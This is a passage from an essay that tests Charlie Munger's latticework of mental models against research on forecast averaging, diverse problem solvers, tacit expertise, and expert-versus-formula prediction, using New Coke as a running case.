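The biggest shortfall was in servings. Munger's plan required Coca-Cola to supply 12.5 percent of the water people drink, but by his measure it now supplies about 3.4 percent. Americans began drinking less soda around the end of the 1990s, as many worried about sugar and switched to bottled water. Revenue growth now comes mostly from charging more. Coca-Cola (2026) reported that organic revenue, which leaves out currency changes and acquisitions, rose 5 percent in 2025, with price increases and changes in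 product mix contributing about 4 points.

Profit per serving is also far below the plan. Coca-Cola's 2025 revenue of $47.9 billion comes to about 6 cents a serving, because the company mainly sells concentrate to bottlers. To earn Munger's 4 cents, it would have to keep two-thirds of its revenue as profit.

The share price was a further problem. Coca-Cola earned about $3.5 billion in 1996, so investors were paying roughly 36 times its profits. In his puzzle, Munger valued the 2034 company at only 17 times profits. Profits therefore had to grow by almost 10 percent a year for 38 years for the company's value to grow by 7.6 percent a year. Munger's "only 8 percent" made the task look easier than it was, as the elementary arithmetic he wanted everyone to use shows.

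Some of his assumptions were good. The world's population passed 8 billion in 2022, and he foresaw that calorie-free sweeteners would help the company. But the main causes in his pitch (conditioning, social proof, advertising and wide distribution) all continued after 1996, while servings grew about half as fast as he needed. These causes help explain why people drink Coke, but they don't predict how much more of it people will drink.

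Munger compared the company's growth to an autocatalytic reaction but didn't mention that such a reaction slows down once its ingredients run out. He also inverted the problem by listing four dangers, but he didn't include the possibility that customers might come to want less sugar. A reader in 1996 could have accepted every psychological step in his pitch and still not known whether to expect servings to grow by 3 or 6 percent a year.

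## Why might several rough models beat one?

New Coke and Munger's fortune are both weak evidence that many models work better than one. A mathematical argument also supports the idea without relying on either. Rough forecasts tend to be wrong in different directions, so averaging them cancels some of the error, and it cancels more when the errors differ more. However, Munger usually combined his models in some way other than averaging.

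### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose a manager uses three models to forecast what percentage of customers a new formula will drive away. The forecasts are 2, 10 and 24 percent, and the true figure is 11.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the truth (11) | Squared distance from the average forecast (12) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 24 | 169 | 144 |
| Average of the column | 83.67 | 82.67 |

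The average forecast, 12, misses by one point, so its squared error is 1. That is exactly the difference between the two averages in the table. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem, and it holds for any set of forecasts:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The proof splits each forecast's error into its difference from the average forecast and the average forecast's own error. Squaring the sum of these two parts gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel across all the forecasts because the differences from the average add up to zero.

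*Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) applies the theorem to seven experts who predicted when teams would pick 12 players in the 2005 National Football League draft. The experts' average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had a squared error of 34.4. The best single expert had an error of 75. Page writes that "crowds are not wise, but crowds of models are," and he thinks individuals should also carry several models.

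The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that Page has only rearranged a standard result in statistics. That is true, and the theorem guarantees only that the average does at least as well as a typical forecast, not that it beats the best one. In the example, the forecast of 10 was exactly as good as the average, so a manager who knew which model to trust would have gained nothing by averaging.

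Adding disagreement for its own sake does not help either. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the average error and the variance both depend on the same forecasts, so raising one can change the other. Page has made much the same point. If the highest forecast had been 60 instead of 24, the variance would have been about eight times as large, but the average forecast would have been 24 and its squared error 169. A bad model improves the average only if its error offsets the errors of the others.

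### Errors that the models share

Forecasts that are wrong for the same reason do not cancel. Suppose n forecasts are right on average, each has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. The average then has this variance:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging five forecasts with independent errors of equal variance would leave 20 percent of the error variance of a single forecast. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, averaging leaves (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68 percent.

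| Number of forecasts | Variance left, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 90 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

If the models have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, going from five to Munger's 90 hardly helps, and even an infinite number would help less than two independent ones. Two models with a low correlation are more useful than dozens that resemble each other.

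Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasts share. A more general formula in a set of slides by Page includes the squared bias as a separate term, which does not shrink as more forecasts are added. Coca-Cola's taste tests had this problem, because the company never asked tasters about losing the old drink, and adding more tasters could not make up for that.

One person's models are unlikely to be independent, because the same person chooses them, feeds them the same facts, guesses the missing numbers and may want a particular answer. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, then asked them the same questions again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, but an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one made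 three weeks later helped about a third as much.

Models from different subjects should do better than a repeated guess, because they direct attention to different facts. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that second guesses helped more when people first assumed their original answer was wrong and thought about why, which resembles Munger's inversion. So one person can get some of the benefit of a crowd, but probably much less than you would expect from the number of models on the list.

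Counting models is also harder than counting people. If one model forecasts a loss of 24 percent and another forecasts a loss of 2 percent, the average is 13. If the manager adds a slightly altered copy of the first model, which forecasts 22, the average rises to 16, although the manager has learned almost nothing. Munger's list has this problem because, as he admitted, its tendencies overlap.

### Searching for an answer

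Page's other well-known result comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which he and Lu Hong reported that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals at finding solutions. Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues later repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019).

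The simulation has 2,000 points in a loop, each with a random height that represents the quality of an answer. Each problem-solver is a program with three step sizes between 1 and 12. It checks the points those distances ahead, moves when it finds a higher one, and stops when none is higher. The next program on the team then starts where the last one stopped. Over 1,000 sets of random heights, teams of nine randomly chosen programs reached an average height of 94.82, while teams of the nine best programs reached 92.53. The random team did better 97.6 percent of the time.

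The best programs lost because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others usually could not improve on its answer.

Hong and Page also published a theorem stating, roughly, that diversity beats ability when the problem is hard, all the solvers are competent, every answer except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and large teams come from a large pool. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this theorem has almost no content.

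Thompson's illustration uses six problem-solvers and a die. Rolling the die 50 times gives a team of 50, with repeats, that almost certainly includes all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best answer together. Rolling it 10,000 times gives a longer list, and the best 50 on that list are all copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random team wins only because it includes all six solvers, even the best one. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem is no guide to hiring.

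Thompson also found a counterexample that involved tied answers, and noted that an extra assumption would rule it out. Thompson thought randomness explained the simulation's result, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. But Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which Thompson used, treats the step lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams that covered as many step sizes as possible, and these beat the random teams. So variety does seem to be the cause, at least in this simulation.

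The same researchers found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a fully random landscape, doing well on one problem does not predict doing well on the next, so the "best" programs are just lucky. When the researchers made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby answers had similar quality, skill carried over between problems and the best programs usually won narrowly. The random teams again did better on some smooth landscapes when the programs could choose from a wider range of steps.

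Other models also give mixed results. Romaniega proved that the able team wins in a version where members can disagree and one member of the diverse team makes one answer worse. *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning* (2023) reports that diversity helped well-connected groups on complex tasks but slowed groups down on simple ones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

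Thompson's complaint about copies is less of a problem for Munger than for employers, because a person who applies one idea to a problem ten times really may get the same answer each time, like the man with a hammer. Trying a different idea when stuck makes sense even without a theorem to justify it.

But in the simulation, every program can immediately check whether a new answer is better. Coca-Cola's executives could not compare New Coke with the alternatives that way before the launch. More models might have helped them think of options, such as withdrawing old Coke from one city first, but the executives would still have had to judge which was best. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) similarly argues that when companies choose new practices, a wider variety of options makes the ability to evaluate them more valuable.

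### Chains and clusters

In principle, one large model that included every factor should make better use of the information than several small ones. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman (2013) prints a letter from a reader, Nick Firoozye, who wonders why combinations of small models sometimes do better and suggests that a lack of data may be one reason. That would apply to New Coke, because a single model would have needed to include how strongly one angry customer influences another, which nobody had measured.

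In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the choice between using one model and using several. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the resulting conclusions, limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

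Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one wrong step can ruin the whole argument. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, from ten propositions that he thought were each 50 to 80 percent likely. If the propositions are independent, the chance that all ten are true is between 0.1 and 11 percent. But if the true probability of one of them is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls by a factor of at least 50,000.

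Coca-Cola reasoned roughly that it was losing customers because of taste, that the new formula tasted better, and that complaints would fade, so it should switch. This argument could be no stronger than its assumption about complaints.

Karnofsky did not want people to give up sequence thinking. He thought the world needed more of it, because it makes assumptions visible and produces new ideas, and he preferred cluster thinking mainly for the final choice between known options. Commenters on the post raised several objections:

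- *Large stakes.* Robert Wiblin imagined someone giving a space charity the top score for importance, 5 out of 5, and then learning that the universe is vastly bigger than they thought. The score cannot rise, so the decision stays the same. Nick Beckstead similarly worried that several confident but minor considerations could outweigh an uncertain warning of a disaster. Karnofsky replied that uncertainty limits a perspective's weight but doesn't determine it, so a moderately certain argument can still count heavily if the stakes are high.
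- *Rationalization.* Helen Toner noted that someone who loses one argument can simply switch to another. Beckstead added that a person with ten arguments may shrug off the loss of one without checking the other nine. Karnofsky said he often could not tell this apart from an honest weighing of many perspectives.
- *Splitting the difference.* Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if two confident models give radically different answers, the truth probably doesn't lie halfway between them. One of the models is probably badly wrong, and the person should find out which. He also raised the problem of near-copies, and Karnofsky agreed that treating models as independent exaggerates how much each new one adds.

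It is unclear whether cluster thinking would have saved Coca-Cola. The executives weighed several kinds of evidence and discounted the focus groups as unreliable, which is roughly how Karnofsky recommends treating a shaky perspective. But he also wanted stronger evidence for unusual actions, and withdrawing the country's best-selling soft drink was very unusual, so his method gives a reason to heed the focus groups' warning too.

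Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* offers a more definite procedure. Taking an outside view means predicting a case from similar past cases, while taking an inside view means working through how this one will unfold. People often disagree about which past cases are similar, so Muehlhauser suggests using several comparisons, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for specific knowledge about the case. For example, a visitor to San Francisco might choose a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food. But a visitor who has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, should expect dinner to taste odd even if the reviews are good.

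For New Coke, the past cases included Tab's new sweetener, diet Coke and the switch to corn syrup, all encouraging. An adjustment would be needed because none of them openly took away a drink with such a following. Adjusting is the most useful step in the procedure but also the easiest to abuse, because someone who likes a plan can always find a reason why the discouraging comparisons don't apply.

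These procedures also need each model to give an answer. A comment on the LessWrong post *making decisions using multiple worldviews* points out that most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things. Compound interest, for example, can't predict how many people will miss old Coke. Of Munger's 90 or so models, perhaps five or ten bear on any one decision, and most of those suggest a direction but not a number.

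### Averaging forecasts and adding causes

What Munger called a lollapalooza effect is larger than any of its causes would produce alone. Reasoning about such effects differs from averaging forecasts, because an average can never be larger than the largest forecast.

If the 2, 10 and 24 percent in the first example are rival forecasts of the total loss, their average is 12 percent. But they could instead be the losses from three separate causes, such as anger at losing the old drink, dislike of the new taste and a Pepsi price cut. If the causes act independently, the share of customers who stay is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.67, so the company loses 33 percent of its customers. It could lose more if the causes strengthen each other. For example, if 5 percent of customers leave in anger and each persuades two others to follow, the loss is 15 percent, although social influence alone would have driven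 nobody away.

Anyone combining two models has to decide whether they describe the same effect or different ones. Deprival and reactance could each predict that 10 percent of customers will rebel, but these would mostly be the same customers, so adding the two figures would count most of them twice. Anger and social influence are different effects, so treating them as rival forecasts would miss their combined effect. Munger told people to look for causes acting together, but he gave no rule for telling these cases apart, and the diversity prediction theorem doesn't provide one.

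Page's concept of superadditivity is closer to Munger's idea. Two methods of improving a product give three options, because a company can use either one or both. Three methods give seven options. Page's example is the ice cream cone, which by his account appeared at the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis when an ice cream seller ran out of cups and the waffle seller next door rolled up some waffles.

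Combining models is useful to an inventor, who can try a combination and discard it if it fails, but it is riskier for someone explaining the past. Ninety models give 4,005 pairs and 117,480 groups of three, and a person who already knows the outcome can search through them until one seems to fit.

### Too many explanations

Even single models can cause this problem. Suppose each of 90 models has a 5 percent chance of seeming to fit an event it had nothing to do with. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one seems to fit is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99 percent. A higher rate may be more realistic for psychological tendencies, because they are vague. If each of Munger's 25 tendencies has a 20 percent chance of seeming to fit, an average of five will seem to fit any event. He found half a dozen in the failed airliner evacuation. Some of them were probably real causes, but the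 count is not good evidence of that.

An explanation supports a method only if the method would have had more trouble explaining the opposite result, and Munger's list could also have explained the result if New Coke had succeeded. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Hanson's warning that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories, and his advice to rely on ones that have already worked on familiar problems. Munger's preference for established textbook ideas partly follows this advice, though an established theory can still be the wrong one for a particular case.

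Writing predictions down beforehand is a better safeguard, because hindsight bias cannot change a dated note. In April 1985, an executive who expected New Coke to follow the pattern of Tab could have written that complaints would fall by June. A colleague who reasoned from deprival and social proof could have written that they would rise as stores ran out of the old drink. Complaints had risen sharply by June, so the executives would have had a clear reason to trust the colleague's model over the other. Both predictions are easy to write now that the result is known, so the executives would have needed to write theirs in April.

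The predictions also have to be specific. Muehlhauser's essay cites the end of rapid growth in computer chip speeds, around 2004, as a case where engineers who understood the physics could forecast better than by extending the long-term trend. A commenter suspected hindsight, and Muehlhauser replied that a researcher was checking the industry's old forecasts. The findings could support either side. Reports had warned of a possible wall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that chips would actually hit it. Reports from 2001 to 2005 also contained speed projections that turned out to be far too high, although the industry described these as targets.

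A written record of predictions can mislead when it draws on many models. Someone who writes down a separate prediction from each of 90 models will nearly always have a success to point to later. They also need to write down the one combined forecast they would act on, with a probability and a date, before they know which predictions are right.

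## When does tacit expertise beat explicit frameworks?

Writing down forecasts can show which models work, but a person still has to pick the right model and apply it well. Critics of the latticework think this ability comes from practice and can't be supplied by a list of ideas. Their best evidence comes from work such as firefighting, where people face many similar situations and soon learn how each turned out. A company that changes the formula of a famous drink has no such history to learn from.

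### Ryle's chess player

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly because he doesn't see which tip fits the position or how to follow it.

Giving him another rule about when to use each tip would not solve the problem, because he would need a further rule to apply that one well, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing more facts. He compared knowledge a person merely stores to the contents of a museum, and knowledge a person can use to the contents of a workshop.

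People who know the rules well can still fail to use them. In 1969 Tversky and Kahneman asked statisticians and experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various studies. The experts trusted their intuition and chose badly, as Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Coca-Cola's executives could likewise have known about deprival and still neglected it.

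Some philosophers think Ryle's argument proves less than he claimed. Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room knows that turning the knob opens the door, and uses that knowledge without stopping to think about it. If people can use facts automatically, the endless series of rules never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further and argued that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way is a way to swim. One objection is that a beginner could learn this by watching a swimmer and still drown. They replied that the beginner doesn't grasp the fact in the practical way that swimming requires. Critics find this notion of a practical grasp obscure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

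This dispute matters less for Munger than it might seem. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a student who has only read about social proof may not understand it in the practical way a decision requires.

Ryle did think maxims were useful to learners, and he called them "banisters for toddlers". He also allowed that a normally competent person may return to maxims when puzzled, to fill a gap in their skill. He was writing about moral conduct, but an experienced executive making an unfamiliar decision is in much the same position. Munger's list can therefore be more useful to experienced people than the chess example suggests.

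### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve of the right size:

radius of the curve ∝ speed² / angle of imbalance

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle has to follow a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and nobody could learn to ride by memorizing it.

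In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A batter attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and will miss if they look at the bat instead. Recognition works the same way. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of Harry Gold, a suspected accomplice, and recognized Gold only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi thought doctors similarly learn to recognize a disease at the bedside from signs they can't fully list.

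Polanyi thought that studying the separate parts of a skill can improve it, provided the person then puts them back together. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958) quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he says that rules can guide an art only if people integrate them into their practical knowledge of it, and that rules "cannot replace this knowledge".

Munger would have agreed with Polanyi's argument, since he told people to arrange their experience on the latticework. But the argument suggests that learning Munger's list of mental models isn't enough to gain his judgment.

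### How fire commanders decide

Gary Klein turned this philosophical idea into a theory that researchers can check. He called it recognition-primed decision making, and it has four steps:

1. *Recognize the situation.* An experienced person sees it as a familiar type, and so knows which goals matter, which cues to watch and what should happen next.
2. *Recall one action.* The usual response to that type of situation comes to mind first.
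3. *Simulate it.* The person imagines carrying it out in this particular case.
4. *Act or adjust.* If the action seems to work, they do it. If not, they change it or try the next most typical one.

In one case, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. He imagined his crew turning her over to fasten it and decided this was too dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason and couldn't find a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which his crew could attach from behind. He considered these options one at a time, in less than a minute, without comparing them to each other.

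The belt was too big for her, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Recognition had quickly given the commander a workable plan, but he realized afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been better.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, based the theory on interviews with 26 fire officers who averaged 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The researchers found 156 points where an officer could have acted differently, and the officers made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute.

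In 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81 percent, the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options in only 18 decisions, and in the other 11 they had to invent a response. The pattern was very different at one fire, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station:

| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
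|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar type | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Invented a response | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

The local firefighters discussed their decisions in groups and eventually brought in consultants, partly because they had never dealt with anything like the pumping station and partly because they had hours to decide. A company planning to replace its main product resembles the pumping station more than a house fire, because the situation is new and there is time to think.

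The interviewers looked first for signs that officers had calculated or compared options, so their expectations probably didn't produce the main finding. But they relied on the officers' memories, a few of them more than five years old, and didn't formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. They also didn't study whether the officers decided correctly, so the results show that experts can act without comparing options, but don't show that comparing them would have worked worse.

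### Chin's criticism of mental models

Cedric Chin, a programmer and manager who writes the business site Commoncog, applies the idea of tacit knowledge to Munger's followers. In *The Mental Model Fallacy*, he argues that people cannot become effective by reading about mental models, especially when the writers don't practice the skill themselves. He says successful people do have better models, but the most valuable ones are tacit, and writing them down loses what makes them work.

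Chin learned this partly from judo. For months he couldn't throw anyone in competition, until he paid less attention to his teacher's instructions and copied the black belts. The instructions made sense to him only after he started winning.

He also asks readers to imagine that Buffett and Munger write down every model they know. He thinks a student who studied the list for a year and then invested against them would lose, because the student would lack their experience. He is probably right, but this shows only that a list is not enough. To find out whether the list helps, someone would have to compare two equally experienced investors, only one of whom had studied it.

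In Commoncog's *A Framework for Putting Mental Models to Practice, Part 1*, Chin reports that reading widely and collecting elementary ideas did not make him substantially better at reaching his goals. In a later forum discussion, he said that he had tried Munger's recommendations for seven or eight years and had mostly failed. His experience is weak evidence because he is one person and can't know how he would have done without the reading, but Munger's success is also one person's experience.

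Chin makes two concessions. He grants that Munger may have meant the models to supplement ordinary mastery, for people already becoming good at their work. That fits what Munger said about experience and circles of competence. Chin also thinks investors may gain more from the models than other people do, because they have to judge many kinds of business and so need ideas about markets, accounting, law and psychology. He first gave good feedback as another reason, but later corrected this, saying that investing does not provide it.

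He also accepts that a written model can occasionally give people words for a pattern they have already noticed, which helps them search for what others know about it. This modest benefit could matter in a company. A manager uneasy about New Coke would have found it easier to persuade colleagues by naming reactance and describing the Miami detergent study.

In the same forum discussion, Chin doubts that Munger thought with a checklist. When Munger discussed a student dormitory's design in an interview, he seemed to reason from ships, whose designers face similar problems. Chin sees this as reasoning by analogy rather than a search through models. But Munger found the idea outside architecture, so the example supports drawing on many fields even if it counts against checklists. It doesn't show that his idea was good. In 2023, after years of criticism, the University of California, Santa Barbara,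 dropped his plan for a dormitory with mostly windowless bedrooms.

Chin's claim that the best models can't survive being written down is too strong. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers identified the nurses' cues by asking about particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital, and the researchers then used them to train new nurses. Munger's general ideas are different because he took them from textbooks, not from the detailed cues of any one job.

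### Where formulas beat experts

Experienced people do much worse in some other fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. Both predicted outcomes such as students' grades or whether a patient would relapse. The formulas used only some of the information the experts had but were more accurate in almost every study.

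The best-known later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Of the 136 studies it covered, 63 favored the formula, 65 found little difference and 8 favored the expert. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a similar advantage for formulas in hiring. Employers' overall impressions of candidates correlated 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the same kind of information.

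A large part of the reason is that experts are inconsistent and may give different answers when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a separate formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's approach without the random variation.

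Psychologists describe this with the lens model equation:

Accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the available cues. Rₛ measures how closely the expert's judgments follow a formula of their own, and G measures how similar the two formulas are. C measures whether the expert knows something useful that the formulas leave out.

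Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7 and G is 0.9. If the expert has no extra knowledge, C is 0 and the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. A formula that applies the expert's own rules with perfect consistency scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C is about 0.3, the expert's extra knowledge adds 0.17, which makes up the difference. Tacit expertise therefore beats a formula when the useful information the expert adds outweighs the noise in the expert's judgments.

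These studies are not direct evidence for Munger's method. A statistical formula gives every cue a fixed weight, whereas a person with 90 mental models still combines them by judgment, much as Meehl's clinicians did. Munger's checklist might help someone consider the same factors each time, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Klein admired experts and Kahneman had spent his career finding errors in their judgment, so both expected to disagree when they began to work together. They found that their evidence came from different kinds of work. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions:

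- *A high-validity environment.* The cues an expert can see must have stable links to what happens next, or to the results of possible actions.
- *Enough practice with feedback.* The expert needs prolonged experience and must learn quickly and clearly whether each judgment was right.

Outcomes can be uncertain even when validity is high. A good poker player loses many hands, but better play reliably improves the odds. Confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy because skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel the same. Goizueta's colleagues could therefore infer little from his certainty about New Coke.

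| Decision | Stable cues | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave a burning building | Heat, noise, smoke and the feel of the roof | Many fires, with results in minutes |
| A move in chess | Patterns of pieces under fixed rules | Thousands of games with clear results |
| Whether a stock is underpriced | Few that the price doesn't already reflect | Slow results, mixed with luck |
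| Replacing a famous formula | Possibly some, but nobody knows how stable | Almost none |

An officer in one of Klein's studies sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together in the usual way. He could do that only because he had been to so many ordinary house fires.

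Chess is even better for learning. Researchers have estimated that a master recognizes between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A person who memorized 90 general principles of chess would lose badly to a master.

Stocks are much harder to predict. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict a stock's return, buyers would already have pushed the price up. They think an analyst can be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is common in most professions.

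Berkshire's record suggests they exaggerate a little, because cheap, safe, high-quality stocks did beat the market for decades. But an investor who buys a few such companies a year and waits ten years for results gets very little feedback. This favors explicit rules about price and quality over a feel for stocks.

### Why a change of formula is so hard to judge

Coca-Cola's executives had expertise in advertising, pricing and dealing with bottlers, but none of them had ever publicly withdrawn the country's best-selling soft drink. Their closest experiences, such as Goizueta's in the Bahamas, differed from that decision in the ways that turned out to matter.

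They failed the second condition more clearly than the first. The anger in the focus groups may have been a valid cue, and someone who had seen 50 similar launches might have recognized it at once. But nobody had seen that many, so nobody could have learned how often such anger spreads. Even with more launches, feedback would have been poor, because a company sees only the outcome of the option it chooses.

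Bad feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. In a much milder case, Coca-Cola's experience with Tab taught its executives that angry letters taper off, which was true of Tab but not of New Coke.

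The lack of similar cases makes explicit models hard to test too. Suppose one model gives a 60 percent chance of a revolt whenever a company withdraws a beloved product, and a rival model gives 20 percent. A single revolt is three times as likely under the first model, so someone who began with even odds should be 75 percent confident in it. Three revolts in a row would raise the odds to 27 to 1, but a company that makes such a change once in 50 years would need at least a century to observe all three.

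A statistical formula would not have helped, because it needs many similar past cases and a measurable outcome. One advantage of explicit ideas here is that an executive with no relevant experience can use evidence from elsewhere. Researchers can state reactance clearly and test it on records or detergents, while a fire commander's intuition is of little use to a drinks company. The evidence helps only if the idea carries over to the new case, which is a separate question.

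Kahneman and Klein also recommend a method that uses both kinds of knowledge. In a premortem, which Klein devised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why, and then each person reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. The method is close to Munger's inversion, but it draws on what experienced people already suspect and makes it easier for them to say it. At Coca-Cola, where every manager George Mihaly spoke to disliked the change, a premortem might have helped more than a psychology lecture, though the executives would still have had to decide how seriously to take the answers.

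### Research on business expertise

Business mixes these environments. A store manager who changes a display sees the effect on sales within days, while a chief executive who buys another company may wait years to learn whether it was a mistake.

The cognitive scientist Lia DiBello concluded from her research that skilled businesspeople understand any business as three connected parts: supply, demand and capital. Strong managers see how a change in one part will affect the other two, while weaker ones concentrate on the part they know best. In her training exercises, teams run a simulated company, usually fail at first, review what went wrong and try again. This gives them in days some of the feedback that ordinary work would spread over years.

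Anyone can learn DiBello's three-part model in a minute, as Munger would like, but managers seem to need practice before they can use it, as Chin would expect. The model is also much smaller than Munger's list, and its ideas all come from business. Much of the evidence comes from programs that DiBello's own company runs, so independent tests would be valuable.

Experience seems to help much less with predicting how consumers will behave. In 1991 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong described 20 consumer studies to different groups and asked them to predict the results. Marketing practitioners were right 58 percent of the time, high-school students 57 percent and professors of consumer behavior 51 percent. This is awkward for Munger as well as for experienced marketers, because the professors knew the most about explicit theory and did no better than guessing. The samples were small,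 with only 16 professors and 12 practitioners, and predicting the results of published experiments differs from running a brand.

Executives are also badly overconfident about the stock market. Over about ten years, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers for ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the market's return. The ranges contained it only 36 percent of the time. Despite knowing their companies' finances well, the officers did not recognize how little they knew about share prices.

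The most encouraging result for experienced managers comes from a 1990 study in which Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared managers' forecasts of catalog sales and coupon use with those of statistical models. A simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The models were consistent, and the managers knew about things the models left out, such as a change in fashion. These managers repeatedly made the same kind of forecast and could check it against sales, which Coca-Cola's executives had no chance to do before April 1985.

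## Do people with broad knowledge judge better than specialists?

Munger thought a broad thinker would often judge better than a specialist, sometimes even on the specialist's own subject. Researchers have compared broad and narrow people in politics, business, mathematics and sport, but they defined "broad" differently. Some measured open-mindedness, some counted the fields a person had published in, and others counted past employers or childhood sports. None compared people who knew the main ideas of a dozen subjects with similar people who didn't, so their results are only indirect evidence about Munger's claim.

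### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to forecast political and economic events. He followed 284 of them, from politics, universities, business and journalism, for 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. They made forecasts inside and outside their own fields. For a typical question, they gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as something rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

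He scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. When well-calibrated experts give events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of those events happen. Experts with good discrimination give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always predicted the long-run average would be well calibrated but would have no discrimination.

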